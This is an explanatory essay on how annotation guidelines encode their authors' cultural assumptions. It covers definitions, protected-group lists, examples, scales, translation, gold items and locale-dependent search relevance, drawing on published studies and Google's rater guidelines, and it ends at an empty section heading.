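# How annotation guidelines encode cultural assumptions, and how to detect and correct them

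## What annotation guidelines are and what their labels are used for

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions, definitions and examples that people follow when they label data. These people are called annotators, though some companies call them raters or assessors. Each thing they label is an item, which might be a comment, a photograph, a chatbot's answer, or a search query paired with a web page. A label may be a category, such as "offensive", or a point on a scale. To build software that sorts comments, developers usually need people to label some by hand first, both to give the software examples and to check its output.

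*Corpus Linguistics* (2024), a set of university lecture notes by Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, lists four elements of a guideline: a definition of the task, a definition of each label, typical examples, and directions for edge cases. Guidelines vary greatly in length. The one for the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text marked up for grammar, is 318 pages long. On crowdsourcing sites, where people do small paid tasks online, the whole guideline often fits on the same screen as the item to be labelled, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) by Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych.

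### How labelled data is made

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide based on a workshop of project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg, recommends that one person "own" the guidelines so that they don't contradict themselves, while engineers and product managers comment on them. Much of the owner's work is writing rules that reflect what the product team wants the software to do, including rules for borderline cases that two experts would otherwise settle differently.

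In the pilot that follows, a few testers independently label the same small set of items. The author then asks those who disagreed how they read the instructions, and rewrites the passages that caused the disagreement. Klie and colleagues advise filling the pilot with awkward cases. They also warn that experts or managers who do the pilot labelling may rely on knowledge they never wrote down, which later annotators will not have. This is a serious problem for a guideline that will be used in other countries, because the pilot team often works in the same building as the author.

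Annotators may be crowdworkers, vendor staff, or the company's own employees. Google, whose search guideline is among the most widely applied, uses vendors. According to *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), Google's overview for the public, the company had about 16,000 raters in November 2023, including roughly 7,000 in North America and 1,000 in Latin America. Together, the 16,000 spoke more than 80 languages. Each rater represents a locale, which is a country or region plus a language, such as English in Singapore. All raters work from the same guideline and must pass a test on it.

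Tests of this kind rely on gold items, whose "correct" labels someone, usually an expert on the project, has fixed in advance. Annotators may meet gold items in the entry test and again later, mixed in with ordinary work. Those who miss too many may have to retrain, redo a batch or leave the job, while those who do well sometimes earn a bonus. The score measures how closely an annotator matches whoever fixed the labels. That is fine when the question is whether a page sells shoes, but much less so when it is whether a joke is in good taste. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that testing annotators against the designers' own gold labels implies that an annotator's job is to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide.

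In the main run, several annotators, typically three or five, label each item. The project team computes inter-annotator agreement (how often annotators give an item the same label, usually corrected for chance) and then resolves disagreements, often by a vote. Some teams use adjudication instead, in which one person, perhaps the guideline's author, chooses the final label. Others use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly. The finished dataset usually holds a single label per item, so later users can't tell a unanimous label from one that won by three votes to two unless the team also publishes the individual labels. Even a unanimous label may be wrong, because the annotators may share a prejudice.

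### Relevance, appropriateness and safety

Annotation guidelines rely heavily on the words "relevant", "appropriate" and "safe", which are vague enough that it helps to pair each with a question.

Relevance is how well a result meets the searcher's need. Google's scale for it, Needs Met, runs from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets". A rater uses the query and the searcher's location to work out what the person probably wanted, then judges how well the result provides it. In Google's example, someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman". A page about the Turkish city of Batman fails because hardly anyone in Anaheim would want it, though the same page might rate very well for a searcher in Turkey.

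An appropriateness label records whether content fits local norms. A swear word, a beach photograph or a joke about the boss can breach a norm without harming anyone. The label depends on whose norms the annotator applies, which a guideline can easily leave unspecified.

A safety label records whether content could cause harm. A courteous, well-written answer that recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller is unsafe. A crude but accurate page on treating jellyfish stings is safe, relevant to a swimmer who has just been stung, and in some places inappropriate. Google separates harm from bad taste in much the same way. It acknowledges in its overview that a lot of web content is "controversial, one-sided, off-putting, or distasteful" without being harmful under the guideline's definition, which raters must follow.

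Problems arise when one label covers more than one of these questions. If the only label is "unacceptable", annotators in one country may use it for rudeness and those in another for danger. Their labels will then differ even if they all agree about which items are rude and which are dangerous.

### An invented example: the workplace rule

Suppose a company sells a messaging app in a dozen countries. A policy writer at head office drafts one guideline for all of them, under which annotators must mark anything "unsuitable for a workplace" as inappropriate. The writer likes the phrase because it is short and needs no legal vocabulary. Colleagues in the same office test it in the pilot and find it easy to apply.

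One of the items is a photograph of four people in office clothes drinking beer at lunch. Drinking during working hours earns a formal warning at head office, so the writer would mark the photograph as inappropriate without hesitation. An annotator in another country, whose company canteen serves beer, sees an ordinary lunch. Another item is a message asking a colleague what she earns, which is an ordinary question in some offices and a shocking one in others. An annotator who has spent ten years on building sites may not picture an office at all.

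A cultural assumption in a guideline is an unwritten belief about what is normal, polite or generally known, which the author holds and relies on annotators to share. The workplace rule contains at least two. It assumes that workplaces are much alike and that workplace manners are the right standard for messages between friends. Both beliefs may be true at head office, which is why the pilot did not expose them. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, use the term "instruction bias" for the broader problem of implicit assumptions in a task's wording, guidelines or interface that shape how annotators respond.

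The author could have specified whose workplace counts. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) does something similar for search by telling raters to set aside personal opinions and "represent the cultural standards" of their locale. The workplace rule gives no such direction, so annotators cannot tell whether the guideline is prescriptive (they should apply the author's rule regardless of their own views) or descriptive (they should report their own judgement).

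### Where the labels go

The most direct use of the labels is to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to new items. The messaging company gives it thousands of labelled photographs, and it learns to reproduce the pattern in the labels, including how they treat beer. It then hides lunch photographs in every country where the app is on sale, as it was trained to do. If the company tests the classifier on more photographs labelled under the same guideline, it will score well because the test contains the same mistake as the training data.

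Labels also steer chatbots, through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its simplest form, which Coyne sets out, it has four steps:

1. Annotators rank different answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that can score any possible answer.
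4. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

Under the workplace rule, annotators comparing two suggestions for a birthday lunch would favour the one without wine. The reward model would learn this preference and apply it to answers no annotator saw. Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but the comparisons still come from annotators following a guideline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists highly detailed instructions among the requirements for collecting such data. It adds that many teams new to the technique use feedback from AI models instead, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

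In search, the link from label to product is less direct. No single rating moves a page up or down Google's results. Google uses ratings to measure how well search is working, to supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results, and to help decide which changes go live. In a side-by-side experiment, raters see one set of results with a proposed change and one without, and say which they prefer. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* counts 124,942 such experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 4,781 launches. If a search company put the workplace rule into its guideline, a change that pushes brewery pages far down the results would therefore test as an improvement. Live experiments with real users might reveal the mistake, provided somebody checked the figures for each country.

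The last use is newer. Developers now often use a language model as a judge, asking it to score an item such as another model's answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) names relevance, fluency and safety among the criteria these judges apply. A judge needs instructions, and guidelines written for people are an obvious source of them. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gives five judges the published annotation guidelines of three benchmarks as the scoring rubric. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) prompt a model with guidelines for labelling diseases and chemicals in medical abstracts. They compare its labels with gold ones and revise the guidelines where the labels differ, much as a project would when training a new annotator.

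OpenAI uses its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, both to evaluate models and as a target in training. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which the judge receives the Model Spec, a conversation, and a short rubric for that conversation. The judge gives a score from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. When the first draft of the Model Spec appeared, RTInsights reported in *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* that the company intended to give it to data labellers as a guideline for RLHF.

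Developers still use human labels to evaluate a judge, usually by testing whether it agrees with people. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a gold-labelled set for this purpose, kept strictly apart from the examples in the prompt and from any training data. This separation stops the model from copying the answers, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the guideline used to produce them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which checks 54 judges against human labels, cautions that those labels may reflect the cultural and linguistic perspectives of a North American annotator pool.

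If a judge's prompt includes the workplace rule, the judge may well mark the beer photograph as inappropriate, and so agree with people who labelled under the same rule at head office. When a rubric's verdict differs from a human label, Guo and Wolfe look for an error in the rubric, in the judge's reading of it, or in the label itself. This procedure is sensible, but it starts from a disagreement, so it misses assumptions that the judge and the people share.

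### Regional label drift

Suppose the messaging company sends the same 1,000 items to annotators in its home country and in one other country. The home annotators mark 160 items as inappropriate, and the others mark 90. The company has to rule out other explanations before it attributes the gap of 70 to culture.

Some of the gap may be random error. People get tired, misread a sentence, or click the wrong button. Different annotators make these mistakes on different items, so with enough labels per item the majority outvotes most of them. A gap caused by such mistakes should therefore shrink as the company adds annotators.

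Regional label drift is a systematic difference between the labels that regions give the same items under the same guideline. If the company recruits new annotators in both countries, the gap will reappear in the same direction and probably on many of the same items, including the beer and the salary question. Adding annotators only makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Klie and colleagues define an unbiased dataset as one free of systematic, nonrandom error, so drift would count as bias if one region's labels were wrong. Under the workplace rule they may not be wrong, because the annotators abroad may be describing their own workplaces accurately.

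Regional label drift is a difference between places and can exist from the first day of a project, but engineers commonly use "drift" for change over time. Klie and colleagues, for example, call a labelling process stable if its output does not drift between earlier and later items, and they list carelessness, practice and a revised guideline among the causes of instability. The two kinds of drift are easy to confuse in real data. Suppose the home annotators finished in March, the guideline's author added a note in April that alcohol matters only if somebody is visibly drunk, and the annotators abroad started in May. Some of the 70 items may then reflect the April note rather than a difference between the countries. Tseng and colleagues recommend recording the date on which each change to a guideline takes effect, and separating clarifications, which leave old labels valid, from modifications,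 which do not. With such a record, a company could at least see that its two sets of labels came from different rules. To measure regional label drift, it would have to have the items labelled again in both countries, in the same weeks and under the same version of the guideline.

Translating a guideline can change what it covers. If one translator chooses a word for "workplace" that normally means an office, and a translator working in another language chooses one that also covers farms and workshops, the two groups of annotators are not quite following the same guideline.

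## How a guideline carries its authors' assumptions into the labels

A single undefined phrase caused the problem in the workplace rule. Lists, examples, scales and translations can also carry an author's assumptions, as can the tests companies use to enforce a guideline.

### Definitions

A definition tends to fit the cases its author had in mind. Suppose a guideline includes the clause "A message is offensive if it contains swearing." An annotator who follows it has to mark "you old bastard" as offensive, even when two old friends in Sydney use it as a greeting. The annotator would also mark a message telling a widow that her husband is better off dead as inoffensive, because it contains no swearing.

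Real guidelines contain definitions just as narrow. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from three crowdsourcing platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. In these documents, the label "foreign language" meant any language except English, so a Venezuelan annotator would have to label Spanish as foreign. Another task asked annotators to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Many of the Latin American workers said this scheme made no sense to them.

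A client of a Bulgarian annotation company wanted different categories: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*). A Vietnamese woman is Asian under the first scheme but has no label under this one.

### Lists of protected groups

Many guidelines count an insult as hate speech only if it targets people for belonging to a listed group. A typical clause might read "Hate speech attacks people because of their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability." Suppose a comment says that Dalits should not be allowed to cook school lunches. Dalits are at the bottom of the caste system, an inherited social ranking found mainly in South Asia. Because the list omits caste, the correct label under this clause is "not hate speech", and adding "caste" would change it. The omission also makes the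 labels less consistent, since some annotators might stretch "race" to cover caste and others would not.

Such lists often come from the law of one country. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) derives an example guideline from Dutch law, whose list covers race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, sexual orientation and disability. That list is reasonable for a company enforcing Dutch law in the Netherlands, but much less so if the company later sends the same guideline to India. Miceli and Posada found many tasks based on the groups that United States law protects, which do not include caste or economic class. In their view, the clients were trying to limit their legal risk, to the detriment of users who face discrimination elsewhere.

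Guidelines written for South Asian languages often include caste. *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* (2022) names it in the definition of hate speech, and *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) has a separate set of labels for comments about caste and class. But *HateDay* (2024) lists the target groups of five Indian hate speech datasets, and caste appears in only three.

Sometimes an author has good reason to leave a group off the list of protected groups. The Burmese guideline in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives "The Burmese military is corrupt!" as an example of a post that is not hate speech, because the military is not a protected group. Adding the military to the list would have shielded it from criticism. The same guideline protects politicians from attacks on their religion, for example, but not from attacks on their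 decisions.

### Examples that annotators copy

Suppose the workplace rule came with one example, "Inappropriate: a colleague holding a beer." Some annotators would conclude that the rule is about drinking at work, while others would think it is about beer and mark a photograph of beer at a family barbecue as inappropriate. In one task that Miceli and Posada describe, all the examples of a "mail truck" were United States Postal Service vehicles. An annotator who sees a post van from another country has to guess whether it counts.

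Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how closely crowdworkers follow the examples in their instructions. They studied 14 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well software understands language. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the collected questions. On average, 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions used the pattern. In one set of questions about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions.

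The researchers tested whether people repeated "how long" simply because it is the natural way to ask. For two of the benchmarks, they compared questions that people had written with and without examples. The usual pattern was much rarer without examples, so the examples had caused at least some of the repetition.

The copying also distorted the test results. When the researchers trained a model only on questions with the pattern, it scored about 25% lower on average on questions without it. For a larger model, the gap was 8%. Both models are now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for current models.

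This is indirect evidence about labelling, because the crowdworkers were writing new items, most of the benchmarks were question-and-answer sets, and the patterns were turns of phrase rather than cultural beliefs. But it suggests that people treat a few examples as a template, which is why Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each annotator a different random selection from a large, varied pool of examples.

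Cui and colleagues later extended the term "instruction bias" from this study to labelling instructions of all kinds, including the prompts that now often replace a written guideline. They warn that changing a prompt from "Is this inappropriate?" to "Is this morally wrong?" can alter a model's labels considerably, and that developers rarely revise prompts or ask the people affected to review them.

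### The reader a guideline imagines

Another common clause is "Mark a comment as offensive if a reasonable person would be offended." Annotators have to imagine this person, and most will probably picture somebody like themselves, or somebody like the guideline's author if they are trying to pass a test. If a customer service message addresses a 70-year-old stranger by his first name, an annotator in Seoul may therefore mark it as offensive while one in California may mark it as acceptable.

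*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of reader affects the labels. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged each of 1,351 tweets. They were asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, 27% of the answers to the first question were "yes", compared with 43% for the second. A guideline's author could therefore raise the share of "offensive" labels on these tweets by more than half by changing whose offence counts.

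The experiment was mainly meant to test a different assumption, that annotators can judge a tweet from its text alone. Sap and colleagues had already found that in two widely used datasets, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier they trained on one of the datasets wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans.

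The researchers therefore told one group of workers which dialect each tweet was probably in, asked another group to consider the author's likely race, and gave a control group no such information. Workers in the control group thought 43% of the African American English tweets could offend anyone, compared with 33% in the dialect group and 30% in the race group. Workers in the control group found 27% of these tweets offensive themselves, compared with 23% in the dialect group and 18% in the race group, but only the race group differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

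The tweets were the same throughout, so the extra line of context must have changed the labels. This does not show which labels were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises research from 2022 in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. So part of the problem is who does the labelling, and a note about dialect may not help much with annotators who dislike the people who speak it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions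 that such notes can even reinforce annotators' prejudices.

### Scale points without anchors

A guideline may ask annotators to "rate how harmful the answer is from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful)" without describing 2, 3 and 4. Two annotators read a chatbot's advice to treat a mild fever with herbal tea. Both think it slightly risky, but one gives it a 2 and the other a 3. If the developers remove every answer rated 3 or above, whether they keep this one depends on which annotator rated it.

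When a whole region tends to give higher numbers, the result is a threshold shift, in which annotators rank the items in the same order but set the cutoffs at different points. The guideline's author is unlikely to notice this in a pilot at head office, where colleagues may share the same sense of what a 3 means.

Anchors matter most in the middle of a scale. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which crowdworkers rating hatefulness agreed more at the extremes. Even physical damage can be hard to grade. At the Bulgarian company that Miceli and colleagues studied, annotators rated how badly the cars in photographs were damaged, and the founder held "alignment meetings" so that they would interpret the scratches and dents in the same way.

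### Translation

In the instruction "Mark the comment if it is offensive", the word "offensive" has at least two reasonable German translations: *beleidigend* (insulting to somebody) and *anstößig* (indecent). A dirty joke about nobody in particular is *anstößig* but not *beleidigend*, so two competent translations can lead annotators to give it opposite labels. Cui and colleagues note that "polite" and "supportive" cause similar difficulties.

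Many companies do not translate their guidelines properly. Of the three platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, two gave instructions only in English, and the third used machine translations that contained errors. Most of the workers they interviewed knew little English, so they relied on Google Translate or on Spanish guides by other workers, which translated definitions and gave advice on how to avoid being banned. Workers who used these guides were in effect following a second guideline, which the original author had probably never seen. One worker kept making mistakes when labelling pictures of bathrooms, because what she called a shower had a different label on the platform.

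Users of a dataset may not know about this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out that the annotators for a 2018 dataset were in Venezuela, and that its creators had not considered whether their location affected the labels or whether they knew enough English.

### Gold items and adjudication

Suppose annotators must match 90% of the gold items to keep their jobs, and one of those items is the lunchtime beer photograph, labelled "inappropriate". The annotator whose canteen serves beer marks it as appropriate and loses a point. She may learn from the correction and mark every later beer as inappropriate. Or she may fail the test and leave, and the remaining annotators' views will then be closer, on average, to head office's. Adjudication has a similar effect at the end of the process, when the author overrules her label and the dataset records only the author's.

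Gonzalo, a worker in Miceli and Posada's study, described this problem in a task on hateful posts. The guideline had many examples, but they were simpler than the posts he had to judge. He said the client would not regard "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently. He also said clients marked work as wrong if it did not match their view.

At the Argentine company, which Miceli and colleagues also studied, annotators took difficult questions to a team leader. The leader could pass them to the quality department, which could pass them to the client, who had the final say. A reviewer there remembered being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it and she concluded, "I had been wrong all along."

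A gold item is fair only if the guideline settles the case, so that an annotator who gets it wrong has misread something. If the guideline doesn't cover the case, only the gold label contains the answer. Having experts choose the labels does not solve this problem. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites earlier research in which experts and crowdworkers showed similar biases. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found that a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans.

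### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Gonzalo struggled partly because nobody had told him whether his own opinion mattered. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide this in advance. The guideline should be either prescriptive, so that annotators apply the author's rule, or descriptive, so that the dataset becomes something like a survey of the annotators' own views.

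A social media company that has to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. If a guideline's author does not choose between them, the labels are hard to use for either purpose. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that two did not clearly follow either approach. One of these had detailed criteria, but they included whether a post "uses a problematic hashtag", which leaves annotators to decide what is problematic.

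To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but with different instructions. The table gives each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

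| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked the prescriptive question but not given the detailed rules. Its members agreed with each other no more than the people giving their personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Evidently, asking about "criteria" was not enough to raise agreement, and people given only a short definition fell back on their own judgement.

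The prescriptive group's higher agreement, a kappa of 0.78, shows that 20 people could apply the same document. Because annotators were assigned at random, this group probably held views as varied as those in the descriptive group, but they were instructed to disregard those views and did so quite consistently. They could have done the same with a document that was wrong, so the kappa doesn't prove that their labels are the most accurate. If annotators in Utrecht and Delhi all followed the Dutch list of protected groups, they could agree perfectly that the comment about Dalits cooking school lunches was not hate speech.

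The figures themselves may not carry over to other projects, because the researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, and every annotator in the experiment was based in the United Kingdom. The experiment therefore did not directly test how a prescriptive guideline works across countries.

Prescriptive guidelines make hidden assumptions easier to challenge, because other people can read the author's view and object to it. But they are laborious to write, and no author can foresee every case. Descriptive guidelines avoid imposing one view, but they need far more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. Careless work is also harder to spot, because an odd label may be a mistake or a sincere belief.

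*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record, with each label, which parts of the guideline they relied on. This makes prescriptive labels easier to trace. A company that did this might discover that annotators in one country applied the rule on "race" to comments about caste, while those in another thought no rule applied.

### Guessing what the client wants

An annotator's pay can depend on matching the client's view even where the guideline does not state it. Miceli and colleagues observed this in Buenos Aires, in an unusual project where the client had supplied no categories. The team had to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and wondered whether a sports utility vehicle was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. The quality analyst explained that "we try to guess what the client would value the most". When the researchers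 asked staff at several companies what quality meant, the answers usually amounted to doing what the client expects.

The pressure is stronger on platforms that can ban workers without notice. The Venezuelan workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed typically earned about 20 dollars a week, when the national minimum wage was, by the researchers' figure, around one dollar a month. Platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of between 5 and 12 dollars, and a worker banned before then lost the money. One set of instructions included both "We value your individual opinion" and "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The first sentence sounds descriptive, but a worker who needs the money will probably act on the second, which sounds prescriptive.

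Workers in richer countries describe similar conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union and a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. About 31% had been suspended at least once, usually without pay, and 53% received no pay for qualifying tests. One former worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent workers with complaints.

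Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers in Kenya often earn only a few dollars a day and are managed largely by opaque algorithms. Their association is campaigning against strict non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements could make it risky for an annotator to show a confusing instruction to anyone outside the project.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, uses the term "performative alignment" for workers suppressing their own judgement to avoid losing pay. There is good evidence that workers have a motive to do this, but much of it comes from interviews, which cannot show how many labels change as a result. A company could measure this by having similar groups of annotators label the same items with and without a penalty for disagreeing.

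Many annotators also feel no conflict. The worker who managed the Bulgarian face project told Miceli and colleagues that sorting people by age and ethnicity was easy: "Everything is clear!" Others found their work easier when clients gave precise instructions, and felt overwhelmed without them. But if annotators in every region do guess what the same client wants, their labels will look alike, and regional label drift will seem smaller than the actual difference in their opinions.

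### How the routes compare with Cui and colleagues' three types

Cui and colleagues divide annotation bias by its origin. Instruction bias comes from the task's design, and annotator bias comes from the annotators' beliefs and habits. Contextual and cultural bias arises when the task assumes one worldview or set of social norms.

Definitions, examples, imagined readers and unanchored scales belong mainly under instruction bias. Translation problems belong under contextual and cultural bias, where Cui and colleagues discuss the word "offensive". A list of protected groups fits both types, because someone wrote the list and because omitting caste matters only in societies that have castes. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and cite Sap and colleagues' study under both instruction bias and annotator bias.

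Gold items and the threat of lost pay are harder to classify. An annotator who marks a beer as inappropriate to keep her job is acting against her own beliefs, so calling the result annotator bias would be misleading. The written instructions may not be at fault either. Cui and colleagues mention the incentives that platforms create but don't treat them as a separate type.

The division by origin is useful for deciding what kind of help a project needs. Cui and colleagues give the example of a gesture that signals patience in Egypt, something positive in Greece and confrontation in Italy. An author who has never been to Egypt is unlikely to think of writing a rule about this gesture, so the project needs people who know the country. The routes are more practical for someone editing a guideline, because each one leads to a particular sentence, example or gold label that the editor can change.

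### The workplace rule, rewritten

The original rule told annotators to mark anything "unsuitable for a workplace" as inappropriate. Before rewriting it, the author has to decide whether it is prescriptive or descriptive. A prescriptive version might read:

> Mark a message or photograph as inappropriate if it (1) shows someone drinking alcohol during their working hours, (2) swears at the person who receives it, unless the people involved are clearly joking, or (3) insults people because of their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, caste or social class. Working hours means the hours of any paid work, including work on farms, on building sites and in private homes. Drinking after work or on a day off does not count. Do not mark questions about pay. These rules come from the staff handbook at our head office and apply to all messages, including those between friends. Follow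 them even if you, or most people in your country, would judge differently. If you cannot tell whether a rule applies, choose "unclear" and say why. We will still pay you as usual.

The guideline now states the original's two assumptions, that the standard comes from one office and that the company applies it to friends as well as colleagues. Once written out, the sentence about friends looks strange, and somebody at head office would probably ask to remove it. A manager abroad can also see that rule 1 will hide ordinary lunch photographs, and can say so before anyone labels them.

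A descriptive version is shorter:

> Imagine that a colleague in your own country and line of work sent you this. Would you find it inappropriate? Please answer for yourself rather than guessing what we or other people would say. We expect answers to differ, and your pay does not depend on your answer.

The choice also determines how the company can use its gold items. Under the prescriptive version, the photograph of four people drinking beer at lunch is a fair test if they are clearly at work that day, because rule 1 determines the label. The photograph has no correct label under the descriptive version, so the company can only check that annotators are paying attention, for instance by asking how many people are in the picture.

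## Relevance judgements: whose search is being judged

The workplace rule did not specify whose workplace counted, so annotators pictured different ones. Relevance labels can go wrong in a similar way when annotators picture different searchers.

Much of the research on relevance labels uses test collections from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers use these collections of documents, queries and relevance labels to rank competing search systems. In older collections, each query usually came with a narrative, a paragraph explaining what the searcher wanted. Annotators only had to decide whether a document was relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) point out that newer collections often omit the narrative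 and use more grades of relevance. The annotator then has to make finer distinctions while guessing what the searcher wanted.

### One query in three locales

A rater might have to grade a page of scores from the National Football League (NFL), the American professional league, for the query "football". Google's Needs Met scale has five main grades: Fails to Meet, Slightly Meets, Moderately Meets, Highly Meets and Fully Meets. Under the *General Guidelines*, a very helpful result for any reasonable meaning of the query earns Highly Meets, and a helpful result for an unlikely meaning earns Slightly Meets. A result fails if almost nobody has the meaning it addresses in mind, such as a page about an overheated pet for the query "hot dog". Fully Meets applies only when almost everyone wants the same specific result, so no result for "football" can earn it.

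The table gives invented but plausible grades for three pages in three locales.

| Result | English (US) | English (GB) | English (AU), searcher in Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL scores | Highly Meets | Slightly Meets | Slightly Meets |
| English Premier League table | Slightly Meets | Highly Meets | Moderately Meets |
| Australian Football League fixtures | Fails to Meet | Fails to Meet | Highly Meets |

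If the task does not specify a locale, an annotator in Dallas and one in Manchester will probably give the NFL page different grades, and both will be right about searchers nearby. Averaging their grades gives Moderately Meets, which is wrong in both cities. Adjudication would not help, because an adjudicator from Dallas would overrule the annotator from Manchester. Specifying only the country may not be enough, since a searcher in Sydney could well mean rugby league.

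### What Google leaves to the annotator

Google avoids much of this problem by giving every query a locale. The latest edition of its guideline is dated 11 September 2025, and *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) still described it as current in October 2026.

Some tasks also show the searcher's city or state. For "minimum wage rate" from Wichita, Kansas, the official Kansas page is useful and the California one is not. For "verbena", a searcher in Austin, Texas, might want either the plant or a local restaurant of that name, while one in Flint, Michigan, can only mean the plant. Location is irrelevant to "how does gravity work". Google doesn't list the queries for which location matters, so annotators ask whether people in one city or country would want something different from people in another, and answer from web research and their own judgement.

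Annotators also have to decide how far people would travel to a swimming pool, which languages those people read, and what the "cultural standards" of the locale are. The guideline is hard to classify as prescriptive or descriptive because Google does not supply the answers, but annotators may not give their own opinions either and have to predict what other people would find useful.

Annotators' grades are predictions, so Google could check them, for example by comparing the grades for "football" in Melbourne with what searchers there go on to read. Without such checks, much depends on how well each annotator knows the locale. Google requires annotators to be "very familiar" with its language and location and to tell their employer if they are not, but someone who needs the work has a reason to keep quiet. Even a well-informed student in Mumbai may struggle to predict what a retired farmer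 in Bihar wants, though both belong to the locale Hindi (IN).

### What the shared examples still fix

All annotators use the same scale and the same definition of a helpful page, wherever they live. Rijo reports that when Google published the full guideline in 2015, its employee Mimi Underwood explained that it reflected "what Google thinks search users want". In one short section, Google tells annotators both to represent their locale and to base their grades on the guideline's "instructions and examples".

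Many of those examples are American. The query "ada" is an example with no dominant meaning, and its three listed common meanings are the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association and the American Diabetes Association, but in Turkish *ada* is the ordinary word for an island. Other examples involve the US high school equivalency diploma, the Social Security retirement age, and a page of coupon codes that is helpful partly because such codes "are very popular in the U.S."

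An annotator in Istanbul can ignore the dentists and still learn that an ambiguous query has no single perfect result. Examples are harder to adapt when their reasoning depends on American conditions. In Google's separate grading of page quality, one hospital's site earns the top grade partly because a US news magazine ranks the hospital among the country's best. A magazine article benefits from its publisher's National Magazine Awards. In a country with few such rankings and prizes, an equally good hospital or magazine would have less evidence of its quality. Google partly allows for this by letting pages earn the top grade without any information about reputation.

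Crowdworkers tend to copy the examples in their instructions, so these American cases may well affect grades abroad. The earlier evidence doesn't show how large the effect might be.

### English pages in other locales

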